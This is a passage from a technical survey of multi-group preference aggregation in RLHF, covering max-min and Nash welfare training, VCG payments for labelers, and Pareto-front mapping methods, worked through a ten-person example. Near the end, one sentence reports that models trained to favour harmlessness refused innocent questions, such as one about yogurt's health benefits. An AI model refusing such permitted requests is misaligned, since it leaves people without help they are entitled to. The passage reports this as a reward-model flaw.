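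If a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently, the best policy has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. A labeler who likes a feature then gains nothing by exaggerating, because a larger positive report can't change the sign of the median. Estimation errors can still flip a sign, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, provided that the comparisons cover all the policies a lie could produce.

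The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. In the ten-person example, B is the only clear response and is neither blunt nor heavily qualified, so the model can't become clearer without becoming less blunt or less qualified.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the policy with the highest total as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. To prove this, they assume that the median of people's weights approaches the average, which is false when preferences are lopsided. If seven in ten people prefer A by 1 and the other three prefer B by 3, the median favours A and the sum favours B, however many people take part. In such cases the method can still protect against lying, but it no longer guarantees high total welfare.

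### Charging people for their influence

Payments offer another way to encourage honesty without giving up the sum. The standard scheme, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves (VCG), charges each person for the harm their report does to others. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that maximises the sum of reported returns, person $i$ pays

$$c_i=\max_{\pi}\sum_{j\neq i}J_j(\pi)-\sum_{j\neq i}J_j(\hat\pi)$$

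If everyone in the example is honest, the developer chooses A, and nobody pays because removing any one person would still leave A as the best choice. If one of the three triples their rewards, B wins. The other nine then get 5.4 instead of the 7 they would have had from A, so the liar pays 1.6 for a true gain of 0.6.

The scheme protects against exaggeration by one person, but not by a group acting together. If all three triple their reported rewards, B wins by enough that no single report changes the result. Each of the three gains 0.6 and pays nothing.

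Park and colleagues adapt VCG to labelers who report probabilities for each answer. The rule chooses the probabilities with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. With a suitable measure of distance, the rule matches their reward-aggregation formulas. They suggest that a government could impose VCG's charges as taxes, or that a company could adjust labelers' pay.

Sun and colleagues consider groups that share the cost of a single fine-tuned model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in one city. Their version of the VCG payment rule accounts for the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and removes the incentive for a group to exaggerate its size. They prove that it remains approximately truthful when the reported rewards contain errors. In their experiments with language models, groups could benefit from lying when there were no payments, and adding payments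 gave them an incentive to be honest.

Other payment schemes are meant to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several that could apply to RLHF, including the Bayesian truth serum, which pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. These schemes suit labelers who might be careless, but a labeler who wants to change the model's behaviour may accept lower pay to do so.

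VCG also brings back the problem of scale, because it has to convert rewards into money. Sun and colleagues normalise each group's rewards and treat a unit of reward as worth the same amount to every member of every group. If one hospital's stake is ten times as large as the others', the charge may be too small to stop that hospital from exaggerating. Letting people state in money how much they value an outcome would solve this, but richer people would then have more influence over the policy.

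## How is a policy trained on max-min or Nash welfare?

To train a policy on the sum of people's rewards, the developer adds up everyone's rewards for each response and uses the usual algorithms to maximise the average total. Max-min and Nash welfare are harder to train on because they don't split into a separate reward for each response. The value of a response depends on how well the policy serves people the rest of the time. In the ten-person example, giving A more often in place of B raises the minimum return if the seven are currently worse off, and lowers it if the three are.

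### Where the minimum is taken

"Maximise the minimum reward" can mean at least three things. For groups $u$, prompts $x$ and responses $y$, they are:

- the minimum of expected returns, $\min_u \mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y[r_u(x,y)]$
- the average of the minimum for each prompt, $\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_u \mathbb{E}_y[r_u(x,y)]\big]$
- the expected minimum for each response, $\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_y\big[\min_u r_u(x,y)\big]$

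For any policy, the first value is at least as large as the second, which is at least as large as the third. Taking the minimum later lets a good answer make up for a bad one.

These three can favour different policies. Suppose the ten people now use two equally common prompts. The seven care more about the first prompt, and the other three people care more about the second.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
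| First prompt, each of the seven | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| First prompt, each of the three | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second prompt, each of the seven | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second prompt, each of the three | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

| Training maximises | First prompt | Second prompt | Everyone's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum per response | B | B | 0.30 |
| Minimum per prompt | ⅓ A, ⅔ C | ⅔ A, ⅓ C | 0.33 |
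| Minimum of expected returns | A | C | 0.50 |

The last policy gives each group the response it prefers on the prompt it cares about most, and all ten people do better if everyone uses both prompts equally often. But if one of the three only ever used the first prompt, that person would get nothing from this policy and would be better off under either of the others.

The expected minimum per response is an ordinary reward function, so a developer can maximise it with standard RLHF. The minimum of expected returns is a different objective and can't be treated this way. Chakraborty and colleagues use the latter, as does the rest of this section unless it states otherwise.

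### Decisions that unfold over time

The same difficulty appears in reinforcement learning with many steps. Standard algorithms compute the value of a state by adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows. The minimum of several total rewards can't be computed this way. If the ambulance spends Monday in the north and Tuesday in the south, each area has it for one day, so the smaller total is 1. But one area goes without it each day, so the daily minimums add up to 0.

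When the states and actions are few enough to list, a developer can avoid the problem by choosing the occupancy measure $d$ directly. Returns are linear in $d$, so max-min becomes a linear program:

$$\max_{d,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)R_i(s,a)\ge t\ \text{ for every person } i$$

Here $d$ must also lie in the occupancy polytope. The solution gives the policy, because $\pi(a|s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ in which the policy takes action $a$. For Nash welfare, the developer maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's returns over the same polytope. This problem is convex, and standard solvers also handle it well. Neither method works directly for a language model, because it has far too many possible responses to list.

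Both programs depend only on *expected* returns, which may not be enough. Tossing a coin once and leaving the ambulance in the winning area for good gives both areas the same expected return as alternating every day. A developer who wants to rule out the single toss has to let the policy depend on how much each area has already received.

Some problems with many people are easier because the people are interchangeable. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, study a central operator that divides limited resources among many participants, such as a platform that sets prices and sends taxis around New York. Their fairness measures never fall when someone's return rises, favour averages over extremes, don't depend on who gets which return, and equal *c* when everyone gets *c*. Examples include the minimum, the geometric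 mean of positive returns, and the generalised Gini function, a weighted sum that gives the largest weight to the worst-off participant.

If the participants are identical, the operator can maximise the platform's return plus the participants' average return, as long as the policy treats participants alike. Randomly shuffling the participants' roles under any policy gives each of them the average return in expectation. Under these fairness measures, an equal division of a given total is at least as good as any other, so shuffling never makes the result worse. The fairest policy is therefore the one with the highest average.

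This shortcut doesn't settle disagreements about a chatbot's answers, because it relies on people being able to swap places, as two identical drivers can swap routes. A member of the seven can't swap with a member of the three, since they want different things from the same response.

### Training for whoever is worst off

Chakraborty and colleagues fit a reward model for each group, after clustering the raters if nobody has labelled them, and then repeat two steps:

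1. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy, and find the group with the lowest.
2. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, less the KL penalty. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in one update.

This can lead to B, even though B is nobody's favourite response. Suppose the policy starts by giving A, B and C equally often, so both groups get 0.533. A language model computes its probabilities from a score for each response, and the table shows how much a policy-gradient step of size one changes those scores.

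| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step for the seven | +0.156 | +0.022 | −0.178 |
| Step for the three | −0.178 | +0.022 | +0.156 |
| Total | −0.022 | +0.044 | −0.022 |

A training step for one group makes its favourite more likely and lowers the probability of the other group's favourite by slightly more, so after one step for each group, only B has become more likely. This depends on taking small steps. If the developer trained the policy fully for the worst-off group each time, with $\beta=0.1$ and an even reference policy, the policy would alternate between giving A 98% of the time and C 98% of the time.

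Small batches can also change the objective. If the same batch of responses is used both to pick the worst-off group and to compute the update, training in effect maximises the expected minimum of the batch averages, rather than the minimum of the groups' expected returns. Take the version of the example in which B is worth only 0.4 to everyone, so that a coin flip between A and C is better, with an expected return of 0.5 for each group. In a batch of four responses to the coin flip, one group usually does worse than the other by chance, and the lower average is only 0.31 in expectation, so training favours B. With a hundred responses the figure is 0.46, and training favours the coin flip. With a single response per batch, the objective becomes the expected minimum per response. A running average over many batches would make the choice of group more reliable.

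The first step also compares the outputs of separately trained reward models, so it has the same problems of scale and zero point. If one model's outputs are all too low, its group always looks worst off, and training optimizes the policy for that group alone.

### Adjusting the weights gradually

A smoother method gives every group a weight $\lambda_u$, with the weights adding up to one, and trains the policy on the weighted sum of rewards. After each policy update, it changes the weights by

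$$\lambda_u\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\lambda_u\,e^{-\eta J_u(\pi)}}{\sum_v\lambda_v\,e^{-\eta J_v(\pi)}}$$

where $J_u(\pi)$ is group $u$'s return and $\eta$ sets the speed. Groups with low returns gain weight. If the seven get 0.70 and the three get 0.45, and the weights start out equal, one update with $\eta=1$ changes them to 0.44 and 0.56. If the returns stayed the same for ten updates, the three would have 92% of the weight. A very large $\eta$ brings back the abrupt switch to the worst-off group.

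Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) uses multiplicative steps like this and trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. But Xiong and Singh describe its target as the worst group's *loss*, which differs from the worst group's return. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, so a group that chooses erratically can have a high loss, and may gain weight, even when the policy serves it well.

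For Nash welfare, each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its current return, and the developer recalculates the weights as training changes the returns. This works badly when a return is close to zero. If the policy gives the three a return of only 0.01, their weight is 30, against about 0.7 for the seven, so a small error in estimating the three's return would greatly change the update.

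Any method that updates the policy and the weights together can fail to converge, because each update to one changes the best choice for the other. The theory often guarantees only that the average policy over all rounds is good. Using that average exactly means keeping many versions of the model and picking one at random for each prompt, which takes a lot of memory for a large model.

### Finding the weights before training

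With a KL penalty, there is a way to find the max-min weights without training the policy at all. The worst-off group's return is the smallest weighted average of all the groups' returns, since the smallest average puts all its weight on the lowest return. The objective is therefore

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda}\;\Big\{\sum_u\lambda_uJ_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big\}$$

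The expression in braces is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so a minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and the minimum. For fixed weights, the inner problem is then ordinary RLHF with the reward $\sum_u\lambda_ur_u$. Its solution is the exponential formula from the first section, and substituting that solution back in leaves a function of the weights alone:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{\sum_u\lambda_ur_u(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

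This is the *dual* of the max-min problem. The developer finds the weights that minimise $D$, then trains the policy once on the resulting weighted reward.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* to make a model more helpful while meeting a minimum standard of safety. They point out that it also applies to max-min training, but add in an appendix that the best weighting always puts all the weight on a single group, so a developer only needs to compute $D$ for each group alone and pick the group with the lowest value.

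The ten-person example shows that this is wrong. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the values of $D$ are:

| Weight on the seven | Weight on the three | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.892 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.795 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.623 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.545** |

The table is symmetric, so putting all the weight on the three also gives 0.892. Equal weights are best and produce a policy that gives B 58% of the time and A and C 21% each. Everyone gets 0.558, or 0.545 after the penalty. A developer who followed the remark would find the two groups tied at 0.892 and train for one of them. If the developer chose the seven, the three would get a return of about 0.01.

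The mistake seems to come from the order of the two steps. For a *fixed* policy, the minimum falls on a single group. But after the swap, the policy changes with the weights, and $D$ is convex, so its minimum can be anywhere. All the weight belongs on one group only if that group is the worst off even under the policy trained for it alone. For example, if we subtracted 1 from all of the three's rewards, their own ideal policy would give them −0.007 and the seven 0.011, so max-min would train for the three alone.

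The entropy of a group's ideal policy, which measures how random the policy is, also can't identify the worst-off group in general. Subtracting 1 from the three's rewards makes them the worst off but leaves their ideal policy, and therefore its entropy, unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, and their estimate of how much data max-min training needs relies on this claim.

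The error in the remark doesn't affect the main method of Huang and colleagues. To minimise $D$, they sample responses from the reference policy, score them with the reward models, and adjust the weights by gradient descent. The slope of $D$ with respect to a group's weight is that group's return under the policy given by the current weights. The developer can estimate this return by counting each sampled response in proportion to $\exp(\sum_u\lambda_ur_u/\beta)$, so the same samples can be used for every set of weights.

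Their test concerned one safety constraint, not groups of people. They used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts to forecast how much safer a 7-billion-parameter model would become under eight weights on safety. They then trained a model with each weight. Six forecasts fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured improvement, and the other two were slightly too low. Training each model took about 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

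The forecasts become less reliable when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reference policy gives B once in a thousand responses and splits the rest evenly between A and C. With equal weights and $\beta=0.01$, the best policy would give B 96% of the time, but a sample of 128 responses has an 88% chance of not including B.

A similar trick works for Nash welfare. For any positive number $J$, $\log J$ is the minimum of $wJ-\log w-1$ over positive $w$, and the minimum occurs at $w=1/J$. If group $u$ makes up a share $n_u$ of the population, maximising $\sum_un_u\log J_u(\pi)$ less the KL penalty leads to the dual problem

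$$\min_{w>0}\;\left\{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{\sum_un_uw_ur_u(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]-\sum_un_u(\log w_u+1)\right\}$$

In the ten-person example with $\beta=0.1$, the solution gives A about 35% of the time, B 62% and C 3%. The seven get 0.72 and the three get 0.40, compared with 0.70 and 0.45 without the penalty. The penalty pulls the policy towards giving each response a third of the time, which hurts the smaller group in this example.

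### Moving towards a target

The projection method of Xiong and Singh covers the whole power-mean family. The developer sets a target level of welfare, *c*, and the method looks for a policy whose returns reach it:

1. Average the groups' returns over all the rounds so far, and treat the result as a point.
2. Find the nearest point at which welfare is at least *c*.
3. Use the direction from the first point to the second as weights, and find the best policy for that weighted sum of rewards.
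4. Repeat, and finish with an even mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

In the ten-person example without a KL penalty, suppose the target is a minimum return of 0.6 and the first policy always gives A. The returns are (1, 0), and the nearest point that meets the target is (1, 0.6). The direction from the returns to that point puts all the weight on the three, so the second policy always gives C. The average return of the two policies is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest point is (0.6, 0.6), so the weights are now equal. B is the best response under equal weights, and it remains the best response in every later round. After ten rounds the mixture gives everyone 0.58, and the shortfall from 0.6 is inversely proportional to the number of rounds.

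The method needs a sensible target *c*. If *c* were 0.3, it would accept any policy that gave both groups a return of at least 0.3. Xiong and Singh prove that, for max-min with *m* reward functions, the minimum return falls short of the best possible by at most $(\sqrt m+1)$ times the error in *c*, or about 2.4 times the error with two groups.

Solving a new training problem in every round would take a lot of compute. In their experiments, Xiong and Singh instead trained one Llama 2 7B policy for each objective and combined the policies' probabilities when generating text. They ran seven rounds and estimated returns from 100 samples. The objectives were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, as scored by existing reward models, so these experiments, too, tested conflicts between goals rather than between people.

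Against max-min training, the results were split.

| Objectives | Projection method | Max-min training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humour | 1.097, 1.297 | 1.530, 1.146 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.034, 0.497 | −0.135, 0.393 |

Max-min training had a higher minimum than the projection method on the first pair (1.146 against 1.097) but a lower one on the second. Xiong and Singh conclude that their method is more stable and performs better, but two comparisons with one win each don't establish that.

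In another test, with two groups that combined the objectives in different ways, the projection method came closer to satisfying both groups than a variant of max-min training in seven of ten comparisons. But the variant maximised the expected minimum per response, while the projection method used expected returns, so this difference in training objective may explain some of the gap.

Another of their baselines combined rewards using a power mean with an exponent of 0.5, which needs rewards of at least zero, so it first replaced every negative reward with zero. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, it finished 1.314 from the target, compared with 0.015 for the projection method. Xiong and Singh suspect that the replacement removed the learning signal, since a bad response and a terrible one both score zero. Training on Nash welfare carries the same risk. Adding a constant to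 the rewards avoids it but weakens the protection for the worst-off.

### Max-min training with simulated raters

In the papers that introduced these methods, the main experimental evidence for max-min training on conflicting groups dates from 2024. Chakraborty and colleagues first returned to their small GPT-2 test with film reviews, where pooled training had failed the minority, who wanted short reviews. Max-min training made the reviews both positive and short. This was a fairly easy compromise, since a short review can also be positive.

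Their larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of groups with opposite instructions. GPT-4 simulated the raters and also judged the results by comparing each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won, with the first group's figure before the second's. In the last column, the first group supplied ten times as much feedback as the second.

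| Groups | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a schoolchild / for a PhD student | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Max-min training gave the second group a win rate 10 to 15 points higher than pooled training on 10:1 data. But according to the setup, the max-min reward models used equal numbers of raters from each group, so this comparison mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of balanced data. Compared with pooled training on balanced data, which is a fairer baseline, max-min raised the lower of the two win rates by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With only 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance, although all three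 are positive.

It is also strange that one model could beat the original both for readers who want answers a schoolchild could understand and for those who want answers only a specialist could understand. Part of the gain probably comes from better answers in general rather than from a better compromise.

The share of feedback from the minority also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that max-min training brought the two groups close to parity only when the minority supplied about 20% of the feedback, the share used in the original experiment.

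## How can the trade-offs between reward models be mapped?

Every policy that a welfare objective selects also maximises some weighted sum of returns, but nobody knows the weights in advance. A developer can instead train policies for many weightings, see what each group gets from each policy, and then choose. Together, these policies map the Pareto front. People can then judge actual behaviour instead of abstract weights, whose effects are hard to predict. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still not like what weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce.

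### What a sweep over weights finds

In the ten-person example, a developer could try a hundred weightings and find only three policies: A when the total weight on the seven is above 0.6, B when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C when it is below 0.4. The developer would miss the Nash policy, 25% A and 75% B, which is optimal only at 0.6, where A and B tie.

A KL penalty turns the jumps between these policies into gradual changes. The table shows the optimal policies when $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time.

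| Weight on the seven | Best without a penalty | A, B, C with the penalty | Return of each of the seven | Return of each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | 72%, 27%, 1% | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | Any mixture of A and B | 47%, 47%, 6% | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.55 | B | 33%, 55%, 12% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | B | 21%, 58%, 21% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

At a weight of 0.55, the smoothed policy gives the three the same 0.45 as the Nash policy, but it gives the seven 0.66 instead of 0.70, because the penalty keeps some probability on C. A weaker penalty loses less reward but makes the policy change more abruptly as the weight changes. With $\beta=0.02$, a weight of 0.578 gives almost exactly the Nash policy. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would miss it, because the policy goes from 99% B at 0.5 to an even split of A and B at 0.6.

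In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) show a similar effect in a small task where an agent can fish or gather wood. They trained nine policies with different weights, and one of the two goods dominated most of the results. Straight sides on the front, like the one between A and B, are a more likely cause than inward curves. The paper cites the common objection that weighted sums miss parts of a front that curve inwards, but a front has no such parts if policies can be random.

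### Scoring a map

The most common score is *hypervolume*. With two groups, it is the area of all the points that are at least as good as a chosen reference point for both groups and no better than some policy on the map for either group. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the map consisting of A, B and C has a hypervolume of 0.36, all of it due to B. Adding the Nash policy raises it to 0.405, and the whole front has 0.60. With a lower reference point, A and C would also add to the area, so comparisons can depend on the developer's choice of reference point.

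Another score is *regret*, how far the best policy on the map falls short of the best possible policy for a given weighting. A map *covers* a weighting if its regret there is within some tolerance. A, B and C together have zero regret at every weighting, even though their hypervolume is well below that of the whole front. With only A and C, the worst regret is 0.1, at equal weights, and a tolerance of 0.05 covers 90% of weightings. Pairing B with either A or C gives a worst regret of 0.4, so the pair with the lowest worst regret is A and C, which leaves out the compromise, B.

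A map with low regret can therefore lack the policy a welfare objective would choose. At a weight of 0.6, A has no regret, but it gives the three nothing. But if a map's regret is at most $\delta$ at every weighting, then for any target policy, some random mixture of the map's policies gives every group a return at most $\delta$ below what the target gives it. This follows from the minimax theorem, since otherwise some weighting would have a regret above $\delta$. In the example, a coin flip between A and C gives everyone 0.5, which is 0.1 less than B would give them.

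### One training run for each weighting

The simplest way to map the trade-offs is to add up the rewards with fixed weights, run ordinary RLHF, and repeat for other weights. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of rewards. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two rewards require 11 runs, three require 66 and five require 1,001. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, needed 102 GPU hours for 11 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model.

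Multi-objective direct preference optimisation avoids the reinforcement learning but still trains one policy per weighting. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reverses the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy to express rewards in terms of the policy's probabilities. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two responses, and $\ell$ the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the policy is optimal for $w r_1+(1-w)r_2$, then

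$$\Delta r_1=\frac{\beta\,\Delta\ell-(1-w)\,\Delta r_2}{w}$$

The developer first fits a model of $r_2$, then adjusts the policy until the right-hand side predicts people's choices on the first objective. Dividing by $w$ is a weakness because, at $w=0.1$, it multiplies any error in $\Delta r_2$ by nine.

### Balancing gradients

A developer can choose new weights at every training step instead of keeping them fixed. The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* computes each reward's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model raises that reward fastest. It then takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If this average isn't zero, a small step along it improves every reward.

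The algorithm would move towards B if it started from an even mixture of A, B and C, but it would stop at once if it started from a policy that splits evenly between A and B, because no change helps both groups. The starting policy therefore largely determines the result, and the method produces one point instead of a map of the trade-offs. Small gradients also have the most influence on the average, so a reward that is already near its maximum can hold back the others.

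*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAPO, which rescales the gradients to reduce this imbalance. On one safety dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GAPO scored 7.92 for harmlessness and 7.48 for helpfulness, compared with 5.94 and 7.34 under the original algorithm. The experiments used gradients from only the model's last layer to save memory.

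P-GAPO, the version of GAPO for drawing a Pareto front, scales every reward's gradient to the same length and adds the gradients using the user's weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a step of length 0.4 along one gradient can never fully undo a step of length 0.6 along the other. So with exact gradients and small enough steps, the reward with the larger weight keeps rising until it can't rise any further, and any compromise between the two rewards depends on when training stops.

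*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which needs much less computation because it works with *advantages*, which measure how much better a response is than the policy's current average. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero and reinforces a response according to its smallest advantage across the rewards. In the ten-person example, if the policy starts from an even mixture, only B is better than average for both groups, so only B gains probability.

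He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a point where no small change improves every reward. But their derivation leaves out the average over responses, and the guarantee can fail if the rule is applied to each response separately. For example, suppose B were worth 0.4 to everyone. At an even mixture, no response would be better than average for both groups, so training would stop with everyone getting 0.467, although never answering B would give everyone 0.5. In experiments with models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum. But each test paired response length with only one other reward (positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness), and some of these pairs may conflict little, since a film review can easily be both long and positive.

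### Combining trained policies

It takes less compute to train one policy per reward and combine the policies afterwards. Rewarded Soups, published in 2023, averages the parameters of the trained networks in proportion to the weights on their rewards. With two rewards, this requires two training runs, which took Lee and colleagues 18.5 GPU hours. The networks must have the same architecture and starting point, and even then the averaged network is not guaranteed to be a good compromise. Bone Soups, a 2025 successor, trains its networks on mixtures of the rewards instead of single rewards. Lee and colleagues found that its front collapsed for some mixtures, including the one Bone Soups recommends.

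Multiplying the policies' probabilities has a firmer justification, which Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, set out. Let $\pi_k$ be the optimal policy for reward $r_k$, with the same reference policy and $\beta$ for every reward. Then

$$\pi_k(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{(r_k(x,y)-V_k(x))/\beta},\qquad V_k(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

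$$\prod_k\pi_k(y|x)^{w_k}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\sum_kw_kr_k(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{-\sum_kw_kV_k(x)/\beta}$$

when the weights add up to one. The last factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to add up to one. What remains is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards.

In the example with $\beta=0.1$ and an even reference policy, the seven's policy answers A 98.2% of the time and B 1.8%, while the three's policy answers C 98.2% of the time and B 1.8%. Choosing between the two policies by coin flip gives B 1.8% of the time. Multiplying them with equal weights gives B 58% of the time, because each policy makes the other group's favourite far less likely than B.

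This depends on very small probabilities being accurate. The seven's policy should answer C about once in 22,000 responses. If imperfect training left that rate at once in 1,000, the product would answer C 56% of the time and B 32%. The developer might never notice the error when testing the seven's policy alone.

Wang and colleagues also use the product for a max-min objective, and choose the weights using samples from the reference policy. They first subtract $V_k$ from each reward, which changes the reward's zero point but not its unit, although they describe this step as putting rewards on a shared scale. $V_k$ is the score of group $k$'s own ideal policy after the KL penalty, so the method minimises the largest alignment gap instead of maximising the lowest return.

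The MPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the rewards. The table shows each model's lowest win rate against the reference model across the three rewards, as judged by language models.

| Method | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Rewarded Soups, equal weights | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Max-min training | 44.6% | 46.1% |

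MPO did best, but at $\beta=0.1$ it was still less helpful than the model it started from. The max-min baseline used separate open-source reward models, so it differed from MPO in training signal as well as method. MPO also has to keep every policy in memory.

Generating text from a product of policies is also difficult because the identity concerns whole responses, but language models produce one token at a time. Multi-objective decoding combines the models' probabilities for each next token, which requires a shared vocabulary and running every model at every step. Rescaling the probabilities after each token generally gives a different result from rescaling them once over whole responses. For example, two models may both give a high probability to an opening word that leads to responses neither considers probable, because combining next-token probabilities doesn't account for later tokens.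 Kim and colleagues give an example in which equal weights produced nearly the same answer as putting all the weight on one reward, apart from a few garbled tokens.

### One model that takes the weights as input

A single model can also learn to follow whatever reward weights it receives. Panacea builds the weights into small adapter layers in the network. Rewards-in-Context puts target reward values in the prompt and trains by imitation on responses labelled with their rewards. To use Rewards-in-Context, the developer must know the range of each reward, and the model may learn quirks of particular reward models. When Lee and colleagues rescored its responses with reward models it hadn't trained on, its Pareto front collapsed.

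He et al. put the reward weights in the prompt. They train on the weighted sum but add a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights. The penalty makes the weights a target for the rewards, so training can reach points on the straight sides of a front. In the fishing task, one model trained this way produced policies spread along the front. But the target can be a poor one. With equal weights in the ten-person example, the target would be a return of 0.5 for each group. A coin flip between A and C meets it exactly. B gives everyone more, 0.6, but avoids the penalty only if the permitted distance is large enough.

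On humour and helpfulness, He and colleagues report a hypervolume of 14.2, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context, 6.8 for separate runs and 6.1 for Rewarded Soups. The comparison with separate runs isn't quite fair, because those covered only five weightings while the other methods covered eleven, and extra points can raise a map's hypervolume but never lower it.

### Training on an adversarial distribution of weightings

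A model that takes reward weights as input is usually trained on weights drawn from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues tried three such distributions and found that the choice matters. One that favoured balanced weights performed best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness.

Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which covers all sets of weights that add up to one and has a parameter $\alpha_i$ for each reward. Each round has two steps:

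1. Draw eight weightings, generate a response for each, and score the responses by their weighted rewards. The method first converts each reward to an approximate rank within the batch, so that rewards with large numbers don't dominate. It then multiplies each $\alpha_i$ by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $g_i$ is the estimated slope of the average score with respect to $\alpha_i$ and $\eta$ sets the speed. This makes weightings with low scores more common.
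2. Draw weightings from the new distribution for 64 prompts, state them in the prompts, and update the model with PPO on the weighted rewards.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The hypervolumes and lowest returns are averages over five runs.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humorous–helpful | Lowest weighted return, harmless–helpful |
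|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per weighting | 101.9 | – | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO used the least compute and scored best on these measures. Its plotted fronts also matched or beat those from separate runs. In theory, separate runs should do at least as well at a given penalty, so they had probably not reached their optimum.

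MAESTRO's advantage mostly disappeared on a summarisation task. Its hypervolume was 1.48, against 1.47 for Bone Soups, and its lowest weighted return was worse (−0.28 against −0.18). The two reward models, for summary quality and faithfulness, ranked pairs of responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off to map. With a different reward model for quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same responses under every weighting.

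One weakness of MAESTRO's objective is that it targets weightings with a low *return*, even when no model could do better. In the ten-person example, always answering B gives a weighted return of 0.6 under every weighting. No model can improve on that in the worst case, because 0.6 is the highest possible return at equal weights. So a model that ignored the weights and always answered B would be optimal for the worst-case objective, but it wouldn't map the trade-offs. Targeting weightings with high regret would avoid this, but it would require an estimate of the best possible return for each weighting. In practice, MAESTRO keeps drawing a range of weightings, which rewards the model for responding to them.

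Better coverage can't correct a faulty reward model. On another dataset, when the weights strongly favoured harmlessness, every method produced models that refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different harmlessness model penalised them.

### Small portfolios with guarantees

A developer who wants to inspect or deploy several policies needs to keep the number small. Kim and colleagues' method, PALM, looks for a small portfolio that covers every weighting, in three stages:

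1. Make a grid of weightings, with extra points where some weights are close to zero.
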